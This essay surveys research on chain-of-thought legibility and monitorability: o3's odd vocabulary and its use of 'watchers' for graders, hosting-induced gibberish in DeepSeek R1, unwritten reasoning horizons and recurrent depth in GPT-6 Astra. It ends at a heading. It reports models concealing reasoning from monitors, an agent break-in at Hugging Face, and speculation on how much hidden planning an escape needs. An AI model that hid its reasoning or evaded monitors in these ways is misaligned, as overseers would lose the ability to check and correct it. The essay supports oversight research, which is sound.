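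*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) shows that a learned word can have effects that ordinary wording rarely reproduces. Africa and Holmes trained models on harmful advice labelled with a learned word, then removed the word. For sports and financial advice, none of 21 typed prompts brought back much of the harmful behaviour, though the method failed for sycophancy and harassment. The method is useful for control, but it doesn't show that people need a new word to understand the concept, because reckless sports advice is already easy to describe.

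None of these experiments with language models tested whether people could learn a concept from the new word for it. An embedding is thousands of numbers that a reader can't interpret, so a person has to learn the concept from a definition or examples. The grandmasters learned from examples alone, without names for the concepts. Names would have become useful afterwards if they had wanted to discuss the concepts with each other.

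## What models write: prose for readers and chains of thought

Most people who check a language model's work can only read its answer and, if the developer shows it, its chain of thought. Many readers now find the answers harder to follow than they used to, and parts of some chains of thought make no sense to anyone. Unfamiliar concepts could cause both problems, but most of the evidence so far points to unfamiliar wording for familiar concepts.

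### Constructions that slow readers down

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to difficulty in reading.

| Construction | Example | Why it is hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pair | "verified red" | The first word gives little hint of the second |
| Object clause without "that" | the house the contractors built | The object comes first, and no word marks the start of the clause |
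| Three or more stacked nouns | horror movie soundtrack generator | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reinterpret a noun |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "this asymmetry bites" | The subject leads the reader to expect a different verb |
| Long dependency | "Has the building had water, mold, structural, or insurance claims?" | The reader has to remember "had" until "claims" arrives |

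The researchers collected text from 14 models. Nine were leading or near-leading models, including four versions of Claude and three of GPT-5.6, and five were small open models. Twelve models chatted about everyday topics such as getting a first dog, nine fixed bugs in real software and explained the fixes, and all 14 wrote essays for school assignments. In the chats and coding sessions, another model played the user.

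All nine leading models used rare word sequences more often than human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs meant for living things. In conversation, most of the models also put more distance between grammatically linked words, strung more nouns together and left "that" out of more clauses.

The human texts were not ideal for comparison. The chats had to be compared with film and television subtitles. For rare word sequences and lifeless subjects, the only human texts were essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12. Clark and colleagues kept only essays with high marks, but an educated adult would probably still use rarer word pairs than a 14-year-old. The researchers also didn't time anyone reading the models' text, so they counted known obstacles to reading but didn't measure how much these slow readers.

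### Translation into Japanese and back

Some of these constructions may be due to the subject matter. An explanation of a software bug, for example, may need several nouns in a row. To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues used a translation model to turn each sentence into Japanese and back into English, which keeps most of the meaning but tends to replace unusual phrasing with common phrasing. If a construction becomes rarer afterwards, the same content could have been worded more plainly.

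For almost all the leading models, rare word pairs became less common after the round trip in all three kinds of text. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that". Clauses with "that" became more common, so the models had tended to leave out the optional "that". The changes were smaller in the essays, where the number of stacked nouns changed significantly for only two models.

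A translation model would probably remove some unusual phrases from any writing, including a person's. But the small Llama models and the base version of Olmo 3, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, showed little or no change in rare word pairs, so the translation model's preference for common phrases can't explain the whole effect.

The round trip also helps to distinguish foreign wording from foreign concepts. Anything that survives two translations can be expressed in ordinary words. For example, "This asymmetry bites" means that the asymmetry causes a problem. The excess of hard constructions is therefore evidence of foreign wording. But if a model had written about a concept that the translation model couldn't express, the round trip would have lost it, and the counts wouldn't have shown the loss.

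Olmo 3 also gives the best evidence about the cause. Clark and colleagues tested three 7-billion-parameter versions: a base model trained only to predict text, an Instruct version trained to follow instructions, and a Think version trained to reason. The effect on rare word sequences grew from the base model to Instruct to Think, where it was as large as in the leading models. Since the three versions are the same size, the difference must come from post-training, but this evidence covers only one family of models.

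More capable models don't always write less readable prose. Claude Opus 5.5 used hard constructions less often than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of these the 95 per cent confidence intervals didn't overlap. Anthropic may have trained the newer model to write more clearly, but the counts can't show what caused the difference.

### A penalty for length

Clark and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards correct answers and discourages long ones. People include optional words partly to help listeners. A model that learns from automatically checked mathematics or code has no listener, and long outputs cost money and use up the limited amount of text it can process at once.

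To test whether a length penalty alone could change a model's grammar, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The reward for each sentence was

R = c × f − λn

where c is 1 if the sentence described the event correctly and 0 otherwise, f is 1 if it had the right format and 0 otherwise, n is its number of tokens, and λ is the penalty for each token. "The book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote" both count as correct, but the first is one token shorter and so earns λ more.

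In half the runs, the researchers also penalised the model for moving away from its original habits, with a strength β. If two correct sentences differ by Δ tokens, the best possible strategy under both penalties is to change the odds of choosing the shorter one as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(λΔ/β)

Suppose the original model writes each version half the time, and one version is a token shorter than the other. With the study's β of 0.04, a λ of 0.01 would raise the shorter version's share to 56 per cent, a λ of 0.03 to 68 per cent and a λ of 0.1 to 92 per cent. When β is zero, only the length of training limits the shift.

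The results followed this pattern. With β at 0.04, the preference for shorter versions rose gradually as the length penalty increased. With β at zero, even the smallest penalty made the model omit "that" more than 98 per cent of the time in the two constructions it was trained on. Without a penalty, the omission rate varied between runs from 0 to 100 per cent.

People sometimes include an optional "that" and sometimes drop it, and they are more likely to include it when the following words are hard to predict. A model that almost always drops it therefore leaves it out even where it would help readers most.

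The habit also spread to similar phrases that the model hadn't practised, such as "sure the door was locked". But of four unrelated constructions, only one shifted towards the shorter form ("the old house's roof" instead of "the roof of the old house"), and only when β was zero.

This shows that a length penalty can make a model's grammar less human without anyone asking for terse writing. It doesn't show that length penalties caused the style of the leading models, whose training is mostly secret. Leaving out "that" is also very different from writing "this asymmetry bites", where the style comes from the choice of verb rather than a missing word.

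### The vocabulary of o3

Developers usually train a model's final answers to suit readers, but a chain of thought may have no intended reader. The best-known examples of strange reasoning text come from o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage that reads "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats similar words more than ten times. The word "disclaim" also appears often in o3's strange reasoning text.

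These words are too frequent to be slips. In an earlier paper on deceptive behaviour in o3, Schoen and colleagues found that the model used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often as it appears in ordinary web text. o3 also used the strange words more often when answering hard science questions than in the tests for deception.

Other words look normal but have changed their meaning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, examined o3 during part of its capability training, the reinforcement learning that made it better at tasks. Early on, o3 rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" in the post's five test scenarios. Later it used them more often, and increasingly to mean whoever or whatever might be checking or grading its work.

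o3 also used "Redwood", apparently after the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for many things to do with deception, testing or safety. In the same five scenarios, it wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". In one of them the rate reached about 0.35 per 1,000 tokens.

The concept behind "watchers" is ordinary, since anyone who has sat an exam understands being watched and marked. "Redwood" is closer to a new concept, because no single English word covers everything o3 used it for, but a short phrase such as "anything to do with AI safety tests" seems to cover most of it. Both are mainly cases of foreign wording, and they are hard to detect. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to notice the changed meanings, whereas a reader can spot "illusions marinade" immediately.

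The repetition seems to have a different origin. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were relatively infrequent before o3's alignment training, the later stage meant to make it behave safely. This surprised a researcher who had studied the model closely and had attributed all of the strangeness to capability training. Only a few of the early transcripts are public, so outsiders can't check the size of the difference. If the difference is real, capability training changed what some words meant, and alignment training then produced much of the repetition.

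It is unclear whether the repeated words mean anything. In one informal test, a user gave o3 a string of these words and asked what they meant. o3 tried first letters, word lengths, synonyms and a cipher, suggested that the phrase was nonsense, and then wrote it out 14 times in a row. Another user put the same words into a request for a puzzle. o3 ignored them, although it commented on random words inserted in the same way. Neither test is conclusive, because a word could affect o3's reasoning even if o3 can't explain it.

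### Other scripts and shorthand

Foreign wording can also mean a foreign language. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo Research counted how many reasoning tokens were in a non-Latin script:

| Model | Share in a non-Latin script | About one token in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.016% | 6,250 |
| GPT-5.2 (a version called Robin Alpha) | 0.012% | 8,300 |
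| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.55% | 180 |

The share fell slightly between the first two models and then rose about 46-fold, so it doesn't follow capability in any simple way. The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones, and a reader with a dictionary could then recover the meaning. They were more common where the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops.

DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese open model, writes another kind of text that looks like the start of a private language. On long logic puzzles, it drops verbs and spaces, shortens names, and occasionally switches into Chinese. DeepSeek penalised long reasoning during training, so this could be a code that the model developed to save tokens.

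However, some of the shorthand saves no tokens. DeepSeek V3.2 shortened "Dog" to "Dg", which takes two tokens instead of one. A 92-token passage of its notes took only 89 tokens when written out in full. In one Chinese phrase, it used a character that makes no sense but sounds the same as the right one. People who type Chinese phonetically often make this mistake. The model doesn't type, so it probably learned the mistake from text that people typed in a hurry. This shorthand seems to come from human writing, and it is hard to read in the way that a stranger's notes are.

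### How researchers score legibility

Individual examples can't show how common such passages are, so researchers have tried to score the legibility of whole chains of thought. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, wrote instructions that let a language model give two marks from 0 to 4:

- Legibility is whether the user can follow the text. Gibberish gets 0, and so does reasoning entirely in a different language from the question.
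- Coverage is whether the text contains all the steps the user would need to reach the same answer. Reasoning in a foreign language can still get 4.

Scoring readability and completeness separately is useful because a chain of thought can be readable but leave out the important steps, or include every step in a language the user can't read. But neither score is designed to detect concepts foreign to humans, which a model can express in ordinary, readable words.

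Emmons and colleagues tested the scoring by deliberately damaging good chains of thought. Legibility scores fell by at least half when they encoded the text, translated it into an invented language or imitated o3's odd style. Removing steps lowered the coverage scores and often left legibility unchanged.

They then scored five models on hard questions. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% of full marks for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and average coverage ranged from 95.3% to 99.4%. No chain of thought scored below 2 for legibility. The lower marks went mostly to repetitive or convoluted reasoning, and DeepSeek R1 sometimes switched to Chinese.

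These scores are probably somewhat high, because Emmons and colleagues included only questions that the model had answered correctly. They wanted to avoid marking down text from a model that was simply confused, but an overseer also has to read reasoning that went wrong. The marks also came from another language model, which may find some text easier to read than a person would.

### The dispute over DeepSeek R1

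DeepSeek R1 averaged 99.2 per cent for legibility in that study, but *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025), published at about the same time, found its reasoning often illegible. Jose used a language model to help score the reasoning of 14 models, with higher scores for less legible text, and R1 averaged 4.3. In the worst cases, R1's reasoning turned into random words, fragments and foreign characters before it gave a coherent answer. The reasoning of Claude models was much easier to read.

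Jose also reported that larger models tended to produce less legible reasoning than similarly trained smaller ones, and that legibility got worse on harder questions. Cutting off the reasoning once its illegibility passed a threshold reduced accuracy by 53 per cent. If all this held, models would be hardest to monitor where monitoring matters most, and the illegible text would be helping them reach correct answers.

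Another researcher, who had used R1 a great deal and had rarely seen such text, suspected that Jose had used a faulty copy of the model. R1 is an open model, so many companies host it, and some run it badly. Jose had sent every request in the main R1 experiment to one company, Targon. The researcher repeated that experiment on a different host, Novita, with the same code and the same 100 science questions, each asked three times.

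| | Targon (original) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Scores of 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Scores of 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

(The remaining answers were partly correct.)

The rerun produced no gibberish, and R1 answered more questions correctly. The difference was greatest on questions where the original reasoning had an average illegibility score of at least 7. On these, the Targon copy gave wrong answers 78 per cent of the time and the Novita copy 48 per cent. A working copy of a model should do at least as well as a damaged one, so the gibberish most likely came from a fault in Targon's installation rather than from something R1 had learned.

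Jose found the rerun convincing and accepted that the evidence didn't support some of the paper's claims. Other readers had pointed out that the scoring model sometimes rated readable but hard-to-follow text as highly illegible. Jose thought the results for Alibaba's QwQ model might depend less on the host, but wasn't sure.

The rerun also undermines the claim about size. Smaller models trained to imitate R1 scored about 3.3 in Jose's paper. R1's new score is 2.3, and lower scores mean more legible text, so the largest model in this family would be the most legible, unless faulty hosting also raised the smaller models' scores.

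The two researchers still differed slightly over what illegible text does. Jose pointed out that it might help a model reach the right answer even if readable text would help more. That would still worry an overseer, because the model could use text that people can't monitor. The 53 per cent drop in accuracy is weak evidence that illegible text helps, since cutting off a chain of thought also removes any readable reasoning that comes later. A better test would be to have the model continue in plain English from the same point and compare its accuracy.

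### Whether a weaker model can use the reasoning

A judge's opinion of a text measures its usefulness only indirectly. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) instead tested whether a weaker model could use a stronger model's reasoning to solve the same problem. Schut and colleagues used a similar transfer test for chess concepts.

The researchers gave a weak model the first part of a strong model's chain of thought and let it finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer parts, up to the whole chain. Their main score, transfer utility, is the weak model's average accuracy over these lengths.

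Suppose the weak model sees 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of a chain of thought and gets the answer right from 60 per cent onwards. The score is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. If it succeeds only with the complete text, the score is 0.2. A strong model could inflate this score by stating the answer in its first sentence, so a second score measures how evenly the weak model's first successes are spread through the text.

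Roytburg and colleagues tested 12 open models on mathematics, science and law-school logic questions, using more than 84,000 chains of thought. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, at 81 per cent, but ranked 11th of 12 for transfer utility. They found a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and −0.37 after controlling for text length. They conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but teaches weaker ones little.

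The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were the most accurate models after the two GPT-OSS models, and they ranked first and third for transfer utility. Across the 12 models' overall results, the rank correlation between accuracy and transfer utility is only about −0.17, and it rises to +0.27 without the GPT-OSS models. The apparent conflict between accuracy and transfer utility may therefore reflect how OpenAI trained those two models.

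Size makes little difference either. Three families in the study included two sizes:

| Family | Smaller model's rank | Larger model's rank |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion parameters) | 9th | 11th |
| Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion) | 7th | 8th |
| Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion) | 6th | 5th |

The scores seem to matter for oversight in some subjects. When Roytburg and colleagues asked a weak model to judge whether solutions to mathematics problems were correct, it raised fewer false alarms about models with high transfer utility. Transfer utility had a correlation of about 0.9 with the share of alarms that were justified. On graduate-level science questions, the benefit disappeared after they controlled for length. Checking those answers requires facts that the weak model may not know, however clearly the strong model writes.

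A low score usually isn't evidence of a foreign concept. GPT-OSS-120B writes concisely, and a weak model may fail only because the text skips steps, possibly routine algebra, that a stronger model doesn't need. Roytburg and colleagues also didn't test people, who might struggle with different gaps.

### Why reasoning text drifts

1a3orn suggests six possible causes of strange reasoning text, which can overlap:

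- The odd words form a new language that is more efficient for the model.
- They are accidental habits that happened to occur alongside good reasoning, so training rewarded both.
- They work like a break, pushing old text further back so that the model can try a new approach.
- The model is hiding its reasoning.
- The language drifts because nothing keeps it close to English.
- Conflicting tendencies within the model interfere with each other.

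Only the new-language explanation would give much reason to expect foreign concepts. If it is right, removing the odd words should badly damage the model's performance. If the words are an accidental habit, removing them should do little or no harm. If they serve only as a pause, other filler would presumably work about as well. Researchers could run these tests on open models, but the strangest text comes from o3, whose full reasoning OpenAI doesn't publish.

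Researchers also disagree about whether drift is the normal result of rewarding correct answers. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Jose argued that drift happens fairly consistently unless developers push against it. In the same discussion, Schoen cited a Meta report on training a coding model, which found that gibberish usually declined at first but could increase later, when some attempts containing it succeeded and earned rewards. Jose added that DeepSeek had rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced its performance.

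Defenders of this view expect familiar words to change their meaning, as "watchers" did in o3, but don't claim that models invent whole languages. They compare the resulting text to private notes that only the writer can read. Such notes can be hard to monitor even if every word is English.

Their critics think o3's strange language is an accident of one laboratory's training. Models from Google, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others have since matched or passed o3 with reasoning that reads much more like ordinary English, so strange language can't be necessary for high performance. Some later OpenAI models use the same odd words as o3, but OpenAI may have trained them on o3's output or started from the same base model. On this view, a model whose reasoning is readable when reinforcement learning begins will probably keep it readable.

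Other researchers reply that readable reasoning often results from direct pressure during training. Anthropic has said that it trained earlier Claude models on the content of their reasoning and stopped with Claude 4.5. But the newer models first learned from the older ones' reasoning, and in some training episodes for several of them, Anthropic accidentally showed their reasoning to the system that graded their answers. The clear English in Claude's reasoning is therefore poor evidence of whether reasoning stays readable without such pressure.

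However, direct pressure doesn't reliably make reasoning clearer. OpenAI's safety training acted on o3's reasoning and seems to have increased the repetition. Critics also object that the idea of hidden pressure can explain any result, because strange reasoning counts as natural drift and clear reasoning counts as evidence that someone trained the model to be clear. To settle this, a developer would have to train two copies of the same model, one with rewards that affect its reasoning text and one without, and publish samples from every stage.

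## Reasoning that is not written down

A chain of thought can be hard to follow, but people can read it. Models also reason inside the network without writing anything, and they can now do much more this way than they could a year ago. By one estimate from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve, without writing any steps, about half of the competition mathematics problems that take a strong student half an hour.

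### Why long reasoning passes through text

A language model produces one token at a time. For each token, the text so far passes through a stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of the layer below. A layer can also use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not what higher layers computed. The number of layers, or depth, therefore limits how many steps in a row a model can carry out before choosing a token.

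To go further, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back as input for the next step. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing down your working on a hard mathematics problem.

Suppose a model has 40 layers and a calculation takes 200 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. If each layer handles one step, the calculation takes five passes through the layers, and the model has to write down four intermediate results on the way. Real networks don't use their layers this neatly, but the number of layers still limits how many sequential steps they can do without writing anything down.

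The written text also holds much less information than the activity it summarises. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a layer's activity for one word consists of thousands of numbers. Anything the model carries past its depth limit has to fit into tokens it can interpret later, and it learned what tokens mean from human writing. This keeps long reasoning close to human words, but only loosely, because training can change what a word means, as it did with "watchers" in o3's reasoning.

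*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, argues that when models reason in human language, overseers have a unique opportunity to check that reasoning for an intent to misbehave. It acknowledges that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed. The opportunity shrinks if a model can do more of its reasoning between one token and the next.

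### Time horizons without a chain of thought

Researchers measure unwritten reasoning by asking a model for immediate answers to questions that take people different amounts of time. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the time people need for questions it answers correctly half the time, after a correction for lucky guesses. Think Fast, a June 2026 study, estimated GPT-5.5's horizon at 3.0 minutes, with a confidence interval from 0.84 to 62 minutes. Based on models released between 2019 and April 2026, Think Fast forecast that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

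Astra seems to have passed the first of these forecasts already. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same researchers ran the model on 37 of their benchmarks in September 2026 and estimated a horizon between 8 minutes and 1 hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Their main fit for Astra corresponds to this curve:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^0.554)

Here p is the success rate, t is the time a person needs and h is the 50 per cent horizon, which is 18.7 minutes for Astra. The formula gives a success rate of 84 per cent for a task that takes a person one minute and 26 per cent for one that takes two hours. Astra fails about half of the tasks that take a person 18.7 minutes. Because success falls gradually as tasks get longer, it reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of about 1.5 minutes or less.

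The 18.7-minute estimate also depends on imaginary benchmarks. Astra scored at least 98 per cent on 10 of the 37 real ones, which left too few failures to show the limit of its ability. A fit to the real short-answer results gave an estimate of 2.5 hours, with no useful upper bound. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. One reader asked what justified this when the fitted curve predicted otherwise. The researchers replied that the curve is not very informative once a model gets nearly everything right, and that Astra already fails many shorter puzzles. Varying the number and length of the imaginary tasks gave median estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

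The plain scores are more informative than the horizon. Each figure in the table is the percentage of correct answers without written steps.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63 | 100 |
| Working out who holds a false belief | 59 | 99 |
| ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 28 | 92 |
| Competition mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | 1 | 55 |
| Logic puzzles | 3 | 35 |
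| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen (arithmetic grids) | 3 | 15 |

Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, and the average gain was 19.5 percentage points. The researchers used a different prompt for Astra and took one answer per question instead of eight, but they doubt this matters much. The ARC puzzles in this collection needed only a one-token answer, so their scores aren't comparable with those of models that have to produce the whole grid.

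The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, found a similar jump using only mathematics problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives AISI's results as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. AISI warned that Astra's figure might be too high if Astra's training data had included some of the problems. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), says that by December AISI's estimate for Astra was about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 for the models it had tested before.

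### Running the same layers again

Every language model does some unwritten reasoning, also called latent reasoning. A deeper network can do more of it. So can a looped transformer, which has recurrent depth, meaning that some of its layers run several times before the model chooses a token.

Let x be a word's list of numbers when it reaches the loop, and let R stand for everything the looped layers do to it. An ordinary network computes R(x), while a network with three loops computes R(R(R(x))). The extra rounds add only computing time, since every round uses the same parameters.

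If the middle 20 layers of the 40-layer model run four times, its depth becomes 10 + 4 × 20 + 10 = 100 layers. The 200-step calculation then takes two passes instead of five, so the model needs to write one intermediate result instead of four. Even if that result is in clear English, a reader would see only a quarter as much of the working.

Recurrence appeals to developers because it can improve a model's performance without adding parameters. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post written before Astra's release, quotes an estimate that running a block of layers twice makes a model perform as if it had 1.38 times as many parameters. By that estimate, a model with 7.25 trillion parameters would perform like one with 10 trillion.

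The post also explains why looping is a milder change than some people feared. Older recurrent networks carried a hidden state from word to word through a whole text, so they could in principle reason for any length of time without writing anything down. A looped transformer still has to produce a token at the end of its loops, and adding more loops presumably stops helping after some point.

Loop counts don't rise with size in published models. Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 afterwards. Ouro used four loops, and Loopie, the largest looped model in the literature at 20 billion parameters, used two. (The post took these figures from a language model's summary, and its author hadn't read most of the papers.) Nobody outside the companies knows whether a few loops are also best for the largest models. If they are, recurrent depth will add only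 a limited amount of unwritten reasoning.

### What is known about Astra's architecture

The claim that Astra uses recurrent depth comes from an early September 2026 article in The Information, which relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of the model's development. Fortune (2026) reported that the method applies to only part of the architecture. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded within hours that the depth of the company's current models, including Astra, "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that Pachocki didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence, and that OpenAI gave no further details when asked.

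The claim that recurrent depth is used comes from a credible report that OpenAI hasn't disputed, and the limit on depth comes from the company itself. The number of loops isn't public. *How concerned should we be* guesses three or four, working backwards from Pachocki's statement. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so comparing Astra with it doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. After Pachocki's statement, he raised a narrower worry that OpenAI might have kept the number of loops low for now but could easily increase it later. Making an ordinary network deeper, by contrast, means training a new one. *What is neuralese?* adds that outsiders have no direct evidence for OpenAI's claims about depth or the effect on monitoring.

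Defenders reply that loops are nothing special. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that reusing layers adds computation before the next token, as any layer does, and doesn't suppress the chain of thought. A model that loops more may write fewer intermediate steps, but so may a larger model. *How concerned should we be* agrees that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than an ordinary 64-layer model, and suggests that it may be slightly easier, since the repeated layers have less freedom.

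The two sides also disagree about how much depth is too much. The researcher Fabien Roger once proposed that a model still relies mainly on text if it never performs more than 100,000 operations in a row without producing readable words. One pass through GPT-3 takes about 400, so a model could loop 250 times and still meet this standard. Geoffrey Irving, another researcher, considers such limits far too generous. The experts he has consulted on circuit complexity, the study of what networks of simple operations can compute, tell him that only very low limits on depth restrict a network much.

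Think Fast weakly supports Irving's side. Among its open models, a 1.3-fold increase in layers was associated with a doubling of the unwritten time horizon. Taken at face value, this result implies that a model with twice the depth could handle tasks about six times as long (2 = 1.3^2.64, and 2^2.64 ≈ 6.2), so "within a factor of two" would still allow a large change in the time horizon. But models with more layers usually also have more parameters and better training, and the researchers have little confidence in the exact number. Repeating the same layers would probably help less than adding new ones.

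Redwood Research has published a method for calculating "opaque serial depth", a rough measure of how much step-by-step thinking a model can do without putting it into words. The idea comes from a Google DeepMind paper. Redwood Research has separately proposed that AI companies report such figures regularly and have outsiders verify them, which would settle some of the dispute over Astra.

### Scale as a cause

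OpenAI attributes most of the change to causes other than loops. In the same statement, Pachocki said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. One of the causes he has given is better pre-training, which makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning. In *An Alien Mind*, his 6 September essay about keeping increasingly capable AI aligned, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring was "progressively diminishing".

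Two months later, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which found that models that predicted text better after pre-training were also better at reasoning without writing. Some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could make a model better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

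*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) also supports the link with prediction, using evidence from outside OpenAI's work. It collects evidence that a model's perplexity after pre-training is strongly correlated with what it can later do without a chain of thought. Developers lower perplexity by using more parameters, data and computation, so this is one of the more direct connections between scale and what an overseer can see. However, the evidence is about where the reasoning takes place and doesn't show which concepts the model reasons with.

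Steady improvement in prediction also leaves some of the jump unexplained. It would suggest a steady rise in the ability to reason without writing, but the institute's mathematics figure rose more than eightfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Contaminated test problems, recurrent depth and changes in training could each account for part of that increase, and the published results don't separate their effects.

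### The case that hard tasks still need written steps

Without written steps, even Astra solved only 15 per cent of the KenKen puzzles, 24 per cent of the crosswords and 31 per cent of the sudokus. These puzzles require a long series of choices, each depending on earlier ones, and a limit on depth makes this kind of work difficult. If the most dangerous tasks also require such a series, a model would have to write down at least part of its reasoning to carry them out.

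OpenAI tested the argument more directly by telling Astra to work secretly on mathematics problems during a programming job. Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve each problem. It could solve them, but a monitor that read the whole record, including the chain of thought, always detected the mathematics. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) therefore reports no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning in unrelated text. However, the monitor was looking for mathematics unrelated to the job, which is easier than overseeing a model without knowing what to expect.

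In another set of tests, a second model read only Astra's chain of thought and judged what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The judge did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains that left out the evidence, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. Most of the difference disappeared with longer chains.

On some health questions, outside opinions shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought still gave reasons that looked independent of those opinions, and longer chains of thought didn't fix this.

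The argument has two further weak points. One is that the horizon rises as models improve. If it goes from 3 minutes to 20, tasks between those lengths, which a model probably had to write out before, may no longer need writing out. The argument therefore covers fewer tasks with each generation, even if the very hardest ones still need writing.

The other is that a harmful act may not need much reasoning. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, *How concerned should we be* concluded that subverting oversight takes less hidden reasoning than its author had thought, because a model doesn't have to work out a complete plan in one go. Two people who replied to the follow-up on Astra's time horizon found the trend alarming. One suggested that even four minutes of unwritten planning would be more than enough to start considering an escape. The other thought that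 15 minutes to an hour would be too little to evade good monitors or carry out long-term plans, if the companies were competent.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch an AI system. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), finds that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected when it warned of this in May.

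### Whether unwritten reasoning uses stranger concepts

None of this research shows that the concepts in latent reasoning are less human-like than those in written reasoning. The time horizons measure how much a model can do without text, and depth measures how many steps it can take, but neither measures what the steps consist of. The link to machine-native concepts therefore remains an inference.

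The inference has some force. If a long calculation no longer has to pass through tokens, its intermediate results don't need names, and reinforcement learning will reward any internal pattern that leads to the right answer. One commenter on the post about Astra's architecture went further and predicted that models which keep learning after deployment, with no limit on their hidden steps, would develop new concepts and languages that couldn't be translated even in a written chain of thought, though no such model is known to exist.

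There are also reasons for doubt. A looped model is still trained to predict human text, which pushes it toward human concepts just as it does any other model. Unwritten computation also isn't necessarily foreign. The early layers of large models, whose results are never written down, matched human reading times better than the models' final predictions did. And Astra's gains include at least one everyday human skill, working out that someone who left the room has missed what happened. People often do this without putting the steps into words.

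A model could get familiar answers by unfamiliar means. To test this, researchers could train two models on the same text, one with loops and one without, and give them problems that both solve equally well. They could then compare the share of each model's active features that people can name. A simpler experiment would compare a single model's internal activity when it solves a problem with written steps and without them. Either experiment would require access to the model's internals, and only OpenAI has that access for Astra.

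## Experiments that try to keep machine reasoning readable

If some training choices make a model's reasoning hard to follow, others might keep it readable. Researchers have rewarded models for solutions that a weaker model can check, built named concepts into a network, and trained one model to describe another's internal activity. Google has also reported the effects of a penalty that was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning.

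### Prover-verifier games

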